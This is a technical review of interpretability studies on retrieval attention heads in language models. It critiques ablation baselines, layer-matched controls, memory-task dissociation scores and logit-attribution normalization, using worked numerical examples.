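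They also investigated why the attention variant outperformed LOCOS on Gemma-3-27B. LOCOS measures only the direct effect of a head's output on the answer's logit, not how later layers change that output. A tuned lens, a linear map trained for each layer to predict the model's final output, can partly correct for this. With the correction, LOCOS nearly matched the attention variant when many heads were removed, but removing only its top few heads did less damage than it had without the correction. The missing correction is therefore at best a partial explanation.

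In their conference abstract, Gema and colleagues write that LOCOS makes performance collapse at lower head counts than "every attention-based baseline". Their own attention variant is an exception on Gemma-3-27B. The claim also covers few published methods. They discuss HeadKV and CompressKV, two newer attention scores that engineers use to decide how much text each head should keep, but include neither in the ablation tests. They also left out Zhang and colleagues' score, which measures attention from the question to the relevant passage. The attention variant resembles these scores and was a much stronger baseline than the copy score on Qwen3-8B, so the published scores might be too.

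LOCOS was also compared with activation patching, which copies a single head's output from a run with the needle into a run without it and measures how far the answer recovers. Activation patching accounts for everything later layers do, but takes about a hundred times as much compute as LOCOS. The two methods' top ten heads had two in common in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B. The methods therefore disagree, but the comparison did not include an ablation test, which would be needed to show which set of heads matters more to the model.

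### Tests that neither method was built for

LOCOS selected its heads using the non-literal benchmark, so a test on that benchmark favors it even when the trials are new. Gema and colleagues therefore removed the same 50 heads and tested the model on two other tasks. MuSiQue questions require facts from several paragraphs, and BABILong requires the model to follow an object through a story full of irrelevant events. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong.

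Across six models and two tasks, removing LOCOS heads did the most damage in 6 of 12 cases. On MuSiQue, removing the heads chosen by the copy score did more damage in both Gemma models and in OLMo-3.1. Gema and colleagues suggest that questions like MuSiQue's involve both literal and non-literal retrieval. On BABILong, removing the copy-score heads slightly raised accuracy in three models, while removing LOCOS heads lowered it in all six.

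The evidence that LOCOS finds heads that matter for long texts is fairly strong. Disabling the heads it chose lowered accuracy by at least 0.10 in 8 of the 12 cases, whereas disabling random heads kept accuracy within 0.05 of the intact model's in 11. The evidence that LOCOS finds better heads than the copy score is strong on the non-literal benchmark and much weaker elsewhere. An engineer who wants to save memory on multi-paragraph questions with Gemma-3 has reason to prefer the copy score, or to keep the full text for the heads on both lists.

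The comparison also lacks a test of the copy score's heads on the ordinary needle test, the literal retrieval task the score was designed for. Gema and colleagues found that removing LOCOS heads harmed performance on this test in five of six models, but they did not remove the copy score's heads. Doing so would have shown whether the new method replaces the old one for literal retrieval. It would also have checked their version of the copy score, because Wu and colleagues had reported a large drop after removing those heads on the same kind of test.

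### Layers as a rival explanation

The random heads in these experiments came from all layers with equal probability, while LOCOS mostly selects heads from late layers in most of the models. In Qwen3-32B, the ten highest-scoring groups of heads are in layers 54 to 62 of 64, and in Gemma-3-27B they are in layers 41 to 53 of 62. If 50 heads were drawn uniformly from Qwen3-32B, only about seven would be in layers 54 to 62. Gema and colleagues report no layer-matched control, so their random baseline does not rule out that removing 50 heads from those layers would do similar damage whatever the heads' function.

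Two of their other results make that explanation less likely, though neither replaces the control. First, the copy score also favors late layers, though less exclusively, and removing the heads it selects did much less damage. Second, in Gemma-3-12B and OLMo-3.1, the top LOCOS groups are spread over a wide range of layers, and removing 50 heads still brought ROUGE-L close to zero. But the Gemma-3-12B groups extend down to layer 0, where removing heads can affect every later layer.

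*A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads* (2026) gives a procedure that would. It removes layer-matched random sets that contain none of the retrieval heads, using three random seeds. The effect of a set $S$ is

$$E(S) = \bar{r} - t,$$

where $t$ is the score without the selected heads and $\bar{r}$ is the average score without the random ones. For LOCOS on Qwen3-8B, $t$ is 0.000, and the uniform draws put $\bar{r}$ at 0.358 or more. If layer-matched draws gave 0.35, the claim would stand. If they gave 0.10, most of the damage would come from the choice of layers. Three draws are enough to tell those two cases apart if the draws agree closely, but not to establish a low p-value.

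A difference in layers can also distort a comparison between two selection methods. Das (2026), in *Inherited Heads*, studied audio language models that listen to six speakers and have to describe what one of them talks about. Das compared the gaze score, which measures how much attention a head pays to the speaker in question, with a variant that divides this by the head's total attention to the audio. Steering the top 100 heads by each score produced a description of the chosen speaker in the following percentages of trials:

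| Model | Gaze score | Normalized variant | Heads in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 64.7 | 98.3 | 69 |
| SALMONN | 80.7 | 90.7 | 37 |
| Ultravox | 1.7 | 99.0 | 4 |

The gaze score's very poor result on Ultravox could mean that it picked bad heads, or that steering any 100 heads in such early layers would fail. Its heads were in layer 6 on average, while the variant's were in layer 23. The random heads came from the same layers as the variant's, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Das points this out and leaves the question open. Each method in a comparison needs a random baseline matched to its own layers.

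### Mean queries or zeroed queries

Readers also need to know exactly what an ablation did, but Gema and colleagues describe theirs in two ways. In the main text and one appendix, they report replacing each selected head's query with its average over 50 trials. In the appendix that explains the software, they report setting the queries to zero.

These operations are different. With a query of zero, every attention score (the dot product of query and key) is zero, and the softmax gives all available positions the same weight. An average query still produces different scores for different keys. Suppose a text has 3,000 tokens, and the average query gives the first token a score 10 higher than it gives the others. That token then receives

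$$\frac{e^{10}}{e^{10} + 2999} \approx 0.88,$$

or 88 percent of the attention. With a zero query, it receives 0.03 percent. Many heads do attend mainly to the first token when they have nothing to retrieve. The average query can leave such a head near its resting state, while a zero query makes it write a blend of the whole text, which later layers may never have received from it before. Zeroing therefore carries a greater risk of spoofing.

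The descriptions also don't make clear when the ablation applies. One refers to every token position and another to each step of generating the answer. If the heads work normally while the model processes the text, the experiment tests only their role in generating the answer.

This uncertainty doesn't invalidate the comparison between LOCOS and the copy score, as long as both sets of heads were removed with the same code. It does make the size of the effect harder to interpret and to compare with studies that removed heads in another way. Gema and colleagues have released their code, so a reader can check which operation it performs.

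### Reproducing a published result

A fair comparison with a published method requires a correct implementation of it. If an implementation cannot reproduce the original result, a bug may explain its poor performance. Before comparing selection methods, Kadir and Sonntag checked their version of the gaze score against an independent one, and the two chose the same 100 heads.

Negative results need the same check, because a broken experiment often produces no effect. Gandikota and Bau found no working gaze heads in Bunny-3B, another vision-language model. At best, steering produced the chosen panel in 8.3 percent of trials, below the 16.7 percent expected by chance. They used this result to support the hypothesis that gaze heads form only when the image encoder and the language model are trained together. Bunny's encoder stayed frozen while the rest of the model was trained to use it. In Ovis,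 where the same kind of encoder was trained further, steering worked 68.7 percent of the time.

Das repeated the Bunny experiment and did not get the null result. With the panels in a row, gaze heads steered the answer in 38.3 percent of trials, compared with 4.2 percent for random heads. With the panels in a grid, the figures were 40.8 and 22.5 percent. Each random baseline was a single draw, which makes the smaller gap in the grid less convincing. In Das's audio experiments, five draws of the same kind of random set ranged from 0.8 to 65.0 percent.

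Das then looked for a possible cause of the original result. Some models accept only square images, and their standard software crops a wide image to its center. A row of six panels is six times as wide as it is high, so the crop leaves only half of each of the two middle panels. Even a model that followed the steering perfectly could then describe at most two of the six targets. When Das applied this crop, accuracy fell from 38.3 to 15.8 percent, which is about chance. The heads' tendency to attend to the correct panel also disappeared, as a ratio comparing it with shuffled panel labels fell from 1.73 to about 1.

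Gandikota and Bau knew about this problem. They describe replacing the crop with a resize for several model families, but Bunny is not on their list. That does not prove that they cropped Bunny's images, and their code for these models is not public. Das also used 150 of their 500 comic strips, resized the panels and scored answers by their overlap with captions instead of asking a language model to judge. The crop is therefore only a possible cause. Still, the Bunny result is now weak evidence that frozen encoders prevent gaze heads. Looking at the image the model received after preprocessing would have been an easy safeguard.

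### Shared benchmarks

Many of these difficulties arise because each research group chooses its own tasks, interventions and comparison methods. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) fixes these choices in advance for methods for finding circuits. A circuit is a set of model components, and the connections between them, that carries out a task. The benchmark specifies four tasks, four widely used language models and, for each input, the altered input that supplies replacement values. Researchers can develop a method on public data, but the final scores come from a private test set.

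The main measure is how much of the full model's behavior a circuit recovers when everything outside it takes its value from the altered input:

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

Here $m$ is the difference in logits between the correct answer and the answer to the altered input, $C$ is the circuit, $N$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything replaced. If the difference is 4 for the full model, 0 for the fully replaced one and 3 for the circuit, then $f = 0.75$.

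Mueller and colleagues measure $f$ at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1 percent of the connections to all of them, so that their results don't depend on one size. Their circuit-model distance is the area between the curve and a perfect score of 1, so lower is better. A second measure, the area under the curve, is higher for circuits that make the model do better on the task. Studies of attention heads could summarize their ablation curves in a similar way. On Gemma-3-27B, for example, LOCOS was ahead when few heads were removed and the attention variant was ahead when many were, so a comparison at a single value of $k$ could favor either one.

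Random circuits had distances of 0.68 to 0.75, while the best methods came within 0.03 of zero on the task of completing sentences with the right name. Measuring the effect of each connection directly, by activation patching, gave a distance of 0.02 on that task in GPT-2 small but, surprisingly, 0.49 in Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples for this slow method, or that the effects of single connections do not predict what happens when many are replaced together.

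Fixed rules can still favor some methods. Edge attribution patching, a fast method, estimates the importance of connections from gradients. Its distance on the name task in GPT-2 small was 0.03 when it used altered inputs to find the circuit and 0.28 when it used averages. Mueller and colleagues expected the version with altered inputs to do better because the final test also uses them.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used this benchmark. Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits, and the best method depended on the measure. One method, which scores whole paths through the model, had a distance of 0.02 on the name task in GPT-2 small, matching the best entries. On the same task in Qwen-2.5, its distance was 0.57, while several other methods scored 0.01 or 0.02. A paper that tested only GPT-2 small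 could have presented this method as one of the best. Many entries covered only some of the models and tasks, and the organizers did not compare how much computing the methods needed.

The benchmark cannot yet be used to tell which score finds retrieval heads best, because none of its tasks involves finding a passage in a long text. It also counts a whole component as all of its outgoing connections, which makes a circuit built from entire heads look large. Methods that select whole components did poorly, and Mueller and colleagues attribute this largely to this way of measuring size. A benchmark for retrieval heads would need to include long texts with literal and non-literal needles and measure size in heads.

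## Tasks answered from memory as a control

A language model can answer "Which country does Paris belong to?" without a passage to read, because it learned the answer in training. Researchers call such a question a parametric task, since the answer comes from the model's parameters, or weights. These tasks help test whether retrieval heads fetch information from the input text. If they do, removing them should lower scores on questions about the text but not on memory questions. If removing them damages the model generally, both scores should fall.

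### Four possible outcomes

| Text questions | Memory questions | What the result supports | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall | Hold | The heads matter more for using the text than for recall | The text questions were harder, so general damage showed there first |
| Fall | Fall | General damage, or heads that serve both tasks | The memory questions also required reading from the prompt |
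| Hold | Hold | The model needs these heads for neither task | Backup heads, a faulty ablation, or scores with no room to change |
| Hold | Fall | The heads matter more for recall | The memory questions were harder |

If both scores fall, the heads may still retrieve information, because a head can have more than one function, but the experiment gives no evidence that retrieval is special among their functions. The hoped-for outcome in the first row supports only a comparison between the two tasks tested. It wouldn't show whether the model also needs a head for translation, for example. Random head sets must also be tested on both tasks, since any large ablation may reduce recall somewhat.

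### "Control tasks" in probing research

The term "control task" usually means something else in interpretability. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's internal vectors. High accuracy may mean that the vectors encode the property, or only that the probe is powerful enough to learn any labeling. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, therefore gave each distinct word a random label and trained the same kind of probe on those labels, which it could learn only by memorizing them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, gives the resulting measure:

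$$\text{selectivity} = \text{Acc}_{\text{linguistic}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{control}}.$$

The method is still in use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict from a model's internal state whether it would reach the right answer. A probe could do well using only information about a state's position in the text, so one control shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes outperformed this control.

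Both methods subtract a control score. A random-label task, which has no true answers, tests the probe, while a memory task uses questions the intact model should answer correctly to test whether an ablation's damage is selective.

### The dissociation score

Gema and colleagues used three memory tasks to test the heads chosen by LOCOS, their score for non-literal retrieval. The first used city-country pairs. The second used 100 questions about popular entities, such as "Who is the mother of Jesus?", from PopQA, a collection built from a knowledge base. The third was addition and subtraction with two numbers, such as "What is 47 + 23?"

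They combined the results in a dissociation score. Let $R(k)$ be the score on the non-literal benchmark with $k$ heads removed, $P(k)$ the average accuracy on the three memory tasks, and $R_0$ and $P_0$ the same quantities for the intact model. Then

$$DS(k) = \frac{R_0 - R(k)}{R_0} - \frac{P_0 - P(k)}{P_0},$$

the relative drop in retrieval minus the relative drop in memory. A score of 1 means that retrieval is gone and memory intact. A score of 0 means that both fell by the same proportion.

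Gema and colleagues describe memory accuracy as staying near its baseline, and show it in charts. Suppose, for illustration, that removing 50 heads from Qwen3-8B costs 2 percent of memory accuracy whatever the method of choosing them. The intact model scored 0.401 on retrieval, so the results would be:

| Heads removed | Retrieval score | Relative drop | Dissociation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOCOS | 0.000 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
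| Copy score | 0.292 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Random | 0.358 | 0.11 | 0.09 |

The figure for random heads is the lowest Gema and colleagues report for any number of heads, so 0.09 favors the random set.

Because memory loss is the same in every row, the ranking depends entirely on the retrieval drop, which the ablation test had already measured. LOCOS had the highest peak dissociation score in all six models, but much of that result may repeat the earlier finding that ablating its heads harms retrieval more. A high score also doesn't guarantee selectivity. If ablating a set of heads eliminated all retrieval and half of memory, the set would still score 0.50, twice the score of the copy-score heads in the table.

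Comparing memory losses at a similar retrieval drop would be more informative. Disabling five LOCOS heads lowered the retrieval score by 20 percent, and disabling 50 copy-score heads lowered it by 27 percent. Memory accuracy at those two points would show which method harms memory tasks more.

### How the score can flatter a method

Averaging the memory tasks can hide a loss on one of them. Suppose the intact model scores 100 percent on cities, 60 percent on popular entities and 100 percent on arithmetic. If the ablation lowers the popular-entities score to 45 percent, the model loses a quarter of its score on that task, but the average falls only from 86.7 to 81.7 percent, a relative drop of 6 percent. Reporting each task separately avoids this without extra work.

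Choosing $k$ by its score can also make a method look better than it is. Gema and colleagues highlight $k^*$, the number of heads at which a method's dissociation score is highest, out of six sizes from 5 to 50. If the six true scores were equal and each measurement had an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.05, the highest measured score would exceed the true score by about 0.06 on average. The actual inflation is probably smaller, because each larger set contains the smaller ones, which makes their errors correlated. Using $k^*$ also means that each method is compared at the size where it scores highest, rather than at a common size. Fixing $k$ in advance, as Gema and colleagues did at 50 for their tests on other long-text tasks, solves both problems.

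Unequal difficulty is a more serious problem because it can produce a dissociation even when an ablation damages both tasks equally. Suppose a model answers correctly when the right answer's logit exceeds that of the best wrong answer, and that the margin between them is normally distributed across the questions of each task with a standard deviation of 2. A mean margin of 4 on the memory task gives 97.7 percent accuracy, and a mean of $-0.5$ on the text task gives 40.1 percent. If an ablation does general damage by subtracting 1 from every margin, memory accuracy falls to 93.3 percent and text accuracy to 22.7 percent, and the dissociation score is 0.39.

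The same model suggests LOCOS's main result is too large to explain this way. Lowering text accuracy to 1 percent would require reducing every margin by about 4.15, which would also cut memory accuracy to 47 percent. Gema and colleagues, however, saw retrieval collapse while memory stayed near its baseline. A dissociation score of 0.3 or 0.4 would be much weaker evidence.

The easiest remedy is to choose memory questions that are about as hard for the intact model as the text questions. Questions about PopQA's most popular entities are therefore a poor choice, and questions about obscure ones would be more sensitive. Another approach is to measure the overall severity of each ablation. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) removed single heads and larger components to see whether a model's comprehension and production of language suffered differently. It controlled for severity with the Kullback–Leibler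 divergence, which measures how far the ablated model's next-token probabilities have moved from the intact model's. An experimenter could use the same quantity to choose random controls, adding random heads until they disturb the model's predictions on ordinary text as much as the selected heads do. This doesn't put the two tasks on a common scale, however, and *Reading Without a Reader* withdrew an index because it lacked such a scale.

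The memory questions in LOCOS are also much shorter than the text questions. A head that can no longer attend selectively may output a blend of thousands of irrelevant tokens on a text question, but a blend of only the short question itself on a memory question. An experimenter could make the lengths equal by asking the memory questions after the same long text, with the needle removed.

### Double dissociation

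Neuropsychologists face the same difficulty with brain injuries. A patient who fails one test and passes another may have lost a specific ability, or the failed test may just be harder. A double dissociation, in which a second injury produces the opposite pattern, is stronger evidence. In the example with margins, general damage always lowers text scores by a larger proportion than memory scores. If removing one set of heads produces this pattern but removing another lowers memory scores and spares text scores, a difference in difficulty cannot explain both results.

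A double dissociation requires two head sets and two tasks, with every combination tested. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* uses the term more loosely, for a contrast between two head sets on a single task. Its models had to recall a five-character passphrase from a text. In Qwen2.5, removing 58 retrieval heads lowered recall from 1.00 to 0.58, while removing 58 random heads had no effect. This shows that the choice of heads matters but leaves open whether the retrieval heads do anything besides recall the passphrase.

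LOCOS does not have a double dissociation either, although one of its controls could have supplied the missing half. Some heads get a negative LOCOS score because they raise the answer's logit mainly when reading from outside the needle. Gema and colleagues suggest that stored associations may be one reason. If so, removing these heads might have harmed memory and spared retrieval, but removing up to 50 of them left both near baseline. Recall may not depend on a small set of heads, particularly if MLP blocks store most facts, as many researchers believe. In that case, the intervention meant to impair memory would have to remove MLP blocks instead of heads.

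A search for separate sets of heads for tasks answered from memory and tasks answered from the prompt can start by ranking the heads on each kind of task. Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, studied six small models learning tasks from examples in the prompt. For 17 datasets the answers came from stored knowledge, such as a country's capital, and for 16 they came from a passage, such as its sentiment. They scored each head by taking its average output on prompts with correct examples, inserting it into prompts with shuffled examples, and measuring the effect on the right answer's logit. In all but one model, the top heads for the two groups of tasks overlapped little. This is encouraging, but establishing a double dissociation would require removing each set of heads and testing the model on both groups.

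When the two lists overlap, the shared heads make the comparison harder to interpret. Yin and Steinhardt (2025) dealt with this problem in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* They compared induction heads, which continue repeated patterns, with function vector heads, which carry information about the task that the examples demonstrate. Before removing the top heads of one type, they excluded any that were also in the top 2 percent by the other type's score. The same rule would suit a comparison of retrieval heads with recall heads.

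Attempts to separate two functions can also fail. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) searched for sets of heads whose removal makes a model write like people with Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia, two language disorders. In 13 cases the search found a set for each disorder in the same model on the same task, but the two sets shared a median of 54 percent of their heads. Removing heads also lowered the median score on short-answer questions from 8.5 to 4 out of 15. Someone who had looked only at the writing samples could have mistaken these sets for two specialized systems.

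### Earlier evidence on retrieval heads and recall

The idea that masking retrieval heads should spare answers from memory goes back to the first study of these heads. Wu and colleagues tested Mistral-7B on MuSiQue questions, GSM8K math problems and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. When the model had to answer immediately, masking either retrieval heads or random heads made little difference. When it wrote out its reasoning first, masking retrieval heads lowered its scores significantly. Wu and colleagues took this to mean that immediate answers come mainly from internal knowledge, while written reasoning requires the model to keep looking back at the text.

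Using the same questions in both conditions was a good choice because it keeps the subject matter constant, but the interpretation is less secure. Math problems do not test stored knowledge, since their numbers appear only in the prompt. A 7-billion-parameter model also solves few such problems in one step, so accuracy on immediate answers may already have been too low to fall much.

Gema, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *DeCoRe*, masked up to 100 of the roughly 1,000 heads in Llama-3-8B. They wanted to provoke false answers, which their method then uses to steer the intact model away from errors. Their tests include trivia questions with no supporting text (closed-book) and one set, Natural Questions, both with and without a supporting document. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with averages over several draws for the random heads:

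| Test | Intact | 10 retrieval heads masked | 10 random heads masked | 100 retrieval heads masked | 100 random heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, closed-book | 56.58 | 55.77 | 56.17 | 52.56 | 47.04 |
| PopQA, closed-book | 26.64 | 25.84 | 25.96 | 23.30 | 24.05 |
| Natural Questions, closed-book | 29.04 | 28.81 | 29.27 | 26.25 | 23.96 |
| Natural Questions, with document | 69.68 | 64.26 | 69.45 | 56.61 | 66.54 |

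Masking 100 retrieval heads lowered every closed-book score. Masking 100 random heads lowered the PopQA score by about as much and the other two scores by more, so the loss seems to come from removing a tenth of the model's heads rather than from any role retrieval heads have in recall.

Natural Questions allows the cleanest comparison because it uses the same questions in both formats. The dissociation score is $0.19 - 0.10 = 0.09$ for 100 retrieval heads and $0.05 - 0.17 = -0.13$ for 100 random heads (computed from unrounded figures). Removing retrieval heads did more harm when there was a document to read, and removing random heads did more harm when there was not. Only the with-document half of this apparent double dissociation is firm. With the document, the score without retrieval heads was 11 standard deviations below the average for the random draws, measured by the spread of those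 draws. In the closed-book format, the two averages differed by only 1.2 standard deviations.

### Huang's specificity test

Huang's comparison of copying with arithmetic in GPT-2 small is a similar test, with sums in place of memory questions. The five selected heads affected copying more than arithmetic by 0.139 nats, a difference that Huang calls specificity. Random sets of five heads averaged 0.011, and the middle 90 percent ranged from $-0.130$ to 0.163. Of the 1,000 random sets, 77 scored at least as high as the selected set, which gives a p-value of 0.078. In a larger rerun, which Huang had committed in advance to report, specificity fell to 0.056 and the p-value rose to 0.274. A real but modest preference for copying should have become clearer with more data, so the evidence that these heads matter for copying in particular is weak.

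In DistilGPT2, by contrast, the five selected heads had a specificity of 0.492, and no random set matched them. Removing one of these heads raised the loss on copying by 0.586 nats. Given the specificity, the increase on arithmetic was only about 0.09 nats, compared with 0.27 in GPT-2 small.

DistilGPT2 also got no sums right, so its small arithmetic effect may be due to floor-level performance rather than specialized heads. A task that GPT-2 can perform from memory, such as completing a very common phrase, would have been a better control.

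### When text and memory questions overlap

A model can sometimes answer a question about a text without seeing the text. In *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.2-3B questions with 20 documents each, one of which contained the answer. The model answered 59 percent of the questions correctly. Without the relevant document, it answered 27.6 percent correctly, presumably from memory or by guessing. When they nearly eliminated attention to the relevant document in 20 selected heads, accuracy with all 20 documents fell to 32.0 percent.

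Measured against zero, this is a relative drop of 46 percent, and the heads seem to account for less than half of the model's use of the text. But no intervention on reading could be expected to push accuracy below 27.6 percent. If $R_{\text{none}}$ is the score without the relevant passage, the share of text-dependent performance that an ablation removes is

$$\frac{R_0 - R(k)}{R_0 - R_{\text{none}}} = \frac{0.590 - 0.320}{0.590 - 0.276} = 0.86.$$

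A dissociation score with the uncorrected drop would therefore understate how selective these heads are.

Changing the facts in the text is another way to keep memory from helping. Gema, Jin and colleagues also used NQ-Swap, which replaces the answer in each Natural Questions document with another name. Masking ten retrieval heads lowered the score by 5.4 points on the original documents and 17.7 points on the altered ones. A model that fails to read the answer in an original document may still remember it. In an altered document, the remembered answer is wrong and competes with the text, so the larger drop may exaggerate the loss of reading ability.

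Invented facts avoid both problems, because the model has no stored answer that could help or interfere. Wu and colleagues inspected the model's answers to make sure it could not answer their needle questions from existing knowledge. They also ran a more realistic test with recent news articles. Masking retrieval heads lowered the score on that test by up to 23.1 percent. News works only for models trained before the events, so experimenters must repeat the check for each new model.

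Contamination in the other direction occurs when a memory question requires the model to read something from the prompt. On MMLU, for example, the model has to know the right answer and also find the letter printed next to it. Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, cut Llama-3.1-8B down to its first 18 layers and kept only one head in each of the last two of these. This model scored 66 percent on MMLU. Removing either of the two heads lowered the score to about 25 percent, the score expected from guessing. The average on six other benchmarks of knowledge and common sense stayed at 39 percent.

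An experimenter who used MMLU as the memory control would have concluded that these heads store knowledge. The other benchmarks avoid this problem by comparing the probabilities of complete answers, so the model never has to look up a letter. But their stable scores are weaker evidence than they seem. Some of these benchmarks offer two options and others four, and if the 39 percent is a plain average of accuracies, guessing alone would score about 33 percent. The model was so heavily pruned that it had little knowledge left to lose. It also had no later layers to compensate for a missing head, which may be why Wu and colleagues saw no comparable loss on MMLU in a complete model.

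Other memory tasks also depend on the prompt, though less obviously. In "What is 47 + 23?", attention heads have to move both numbers to the position where the model answers. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the capital of a country is stored in the model's weights, but the model has to infer from the examples that the question is about capitals. Even the answer to "Which country does Paris belong to?" depends on the word "Paris" in the prompt. A memory task can therefore minimize retrieval from the prompt but not eliminate it, so heads that only retrieve from the prompt could still cause a small loss on such a task.

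Questions about a text can also require stored knowledge that isn't enough on its own to answer them. A model can conclude from "Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House" that Yuki has been to Dresden only if it has stored where the opera house is. An ablation that erased this fact would lower the score on the non-literal benchmark even if the model could still find the needle. The city-country questions in LOCOS test similar knowledge. Asking "In which city is the Semper Opera House?" with no text would test exactly the fact the needle question requires.

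### Literal retrieval as a closer control

Memory questions differ from needle questions in length, difficulty and the source of the answer. A literal needle test is closer to the non-literal benchmark. Both involve a long text, a hidden passage and a written answer, and they differ mainly in whether the model can find the answer by matching words. Literal retrieval is therefore a better control for the narrower claim that some heads are used specifically for non-literal retrieval.

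Gema and colleagues removed the same LOCOS heads and tested the models on both literal and non-literal retrieval. The non-literal score fell faster in all six models, and the gap widened as they removed more heads. But the literal score also fell in five of the six, so they conclude that the heads are not strictly specific to non-literal retrieval. They explain this by saying that the set contains some heads that help with both tasks and others that help only when the answer is not a copy.

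Heads of a single kind could produce the same curves if literal retrieval is easier. Words shared by the question and the needle give the model another way to find the passage, so it may be able to lose more heads before it fails. The literal test would then resemble the memory task in the example with margins, where the same amount of damage had different effects.

The heads chosen by the copy score could help decide between these explanations, because removing 50 of them left most of Qwen3-8B's non-literal performance intact. If removing the same 50 heads sharply lowered the literal score, and removing LOCOS heads lowered it less, the result would be a double dissociation that difficulty could not explain. Gema and colleagues did not run that test, and Wu and colleagues found the large literal drop in other models.

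## Projecting head outputs onto unsupported tokens

Direct logit attribution scores a head by how much it adds to the logit of a chosen output token, and LOCOS uses it to rank heads. Even a head unrelated to the question will almost never score exactly zero. An experimenter can find out how large a score to expect from an unrelated head by projecting the output of the head being scored onto unsupported tokens, meaning tokens that the input gives no reason to treat as a correct answer.

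### What the projection measures

Suppose head $h$ writes the vector $a_h$ at the position where the model answers, and $u_y$ is the unembedding row of token $y$. The head's direct contribution to the logit of $y$ is

$$s_h(y) = u_y \cdot a_h.$$

Lu, Lu and colleagues (2025) use this dot product in *TPA* to trace a model's answers to their sources. They work with logits because the heads' logit contributions add up to the total for the whole attention block, while changes in probability computed for each head separately do not, since the softmax is not linear. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) also splits each head's contribution by the position it reads from, to compare how much the system's instructions and the user's message each add to a token's logit.

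The normalization before the unembedding matrix needs the same kind of fold as the one after an attention block, with its scale $r$ fixed at the value from the actual run, as in *The Hydra Effect* (2023). Gema and colleagues leave this step out of LOCOS, arguing that it acts almost like a uniform rescaling. That is true of $r$, but the learned gain $\gamma$ differs between coordinates and can change how heads rank. With $u_y = (1, 1)$, a head that writes $(1.2, 0)$ scores 1.2 and a head that writes $(0, 1)$ scores 1.0. If $\gamma = (1, 2)$, the scores become 1.2 and 2.0. The score should therefore use $\gamma \odot u_y$, unless the software has already multiplied $\gamma$ into the unembedding matrix.

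### Why the raw number is ambiguous

Adding the same amount $c$ to every logit changes no probability, because the factor $e^c$ cancels in the softmax:

$$\frac{e^{z_y + c}}{\sum_v e^{z_v + c}} = \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}.$$

In a vocabulary of three tokens with logits 3, 1 and 0, the first token has a probability of 84 percent. A head that adds 5 to all three logits scores 5 for the first token but does not change the probabilities. A head that adds 1 to the first logit alone scores 1 and raises that token's probability to 94 percent.

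GPT-2's raw logits are around $-100$, an arbitrary offset that can ruin an attribution. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, ran into this problem with AttnLRP, which divides an output score among the input tokens. They tested whether deleting the tokens ranked as important lowered the predicted probability more than deleting the others, as happens about half the time with a random ranking. AttnLRP passed on 6 percent of sentences when they gave it the raw logit, and on 99 percent when they first subtracted the average logit.

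One common remedy, used in *The Hydra Effect* and *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), is to subtract the mean logit over the whole vocabulary. This amounts to projecting onto $u_y - \bar u$, where $\bar u$ is the average unembedding row. The other common remedy is to subtract the logit of one comparison token $y'$, which amounts to projecting onto $u_y - u_{y'}$. Both cancel any constant shift, but they measure different things, because the vocabulary mean gives equal weight to the runner-up and to tokens the model would never produce.

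The effect of a small contribution on the answer's probability $p_y$ suggests a better reference point. To first order,

$$\Delta \log p_y \approx (1 - p_y)\left(s_h(y) - \sum_{v \neq y} \frac{p_v}{1 - p_y}\, s_h(v)\right).$$

The sum is the head's average contribution to the competing tokens, weighted by their probability. It carries the same total weight as the term for the answer. Gema and colleagues derive an equivalent expression to justify LOCOS, but they keep only the answer's term, which they call dominant. If "Yuki" and "Omar" each have a probability of one half and a head adds 4.7 to both logits, the two terms cancel and the head does not help the model choose between them.

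The choice of quantity matters for other attribution methods too. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) ranked prompt tokens by their influence on the same output token's logit, log-probability or probability. The rank correlations between the three rankings were only 0.47 to 0.62.

### The check, step by step

A single comparison token removes a constant shift but gives no idea of the noise. Using many tokens gives both a reference level and a spread:

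1. Take an item that the intact model answers correctly, and record the head's output $a_h$ at the step where the model produces the answer token $y$.
2. Choose $m$ unsupported tokens by a rule fixed in advance.
3. Project $a_h$ onto the answer and onto each unsupported token.
4. Compute the mean $\mu_h$ and the standard deviation $\sigma_h$ of the $m$ unsupported scores.
5. Express the answer's score relative to them:

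$$z_h = \frac{s_h(y) - \mu_h}{\sigma_h}.$$

6. Repeat this on many items with different answers, and average.

The check requires no extra runs of the model, only $m$ more dot products per head and item.

To explain LOCOS, Gema and colleagues use an invented example in which a head places 8 percent of its attention on the word "Kiasma", the name of a museum, and thereby adds 1.3 to the logit of "Yuki". Whether 1.3 is a lot depends on what the head adds to other names. Here are two hypothetical heads with the same raw score:

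| Token | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| Yuki (answer) | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Omar | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Clara | $-0.2$ | 0.7 |
| Diego | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Ingrid | 0.0 | 1.6 |
| Mei | $-0.2$ | 0.6 |
| Mean of the five unsupported names | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| Standard deviation | 0.21 | 0.45 |
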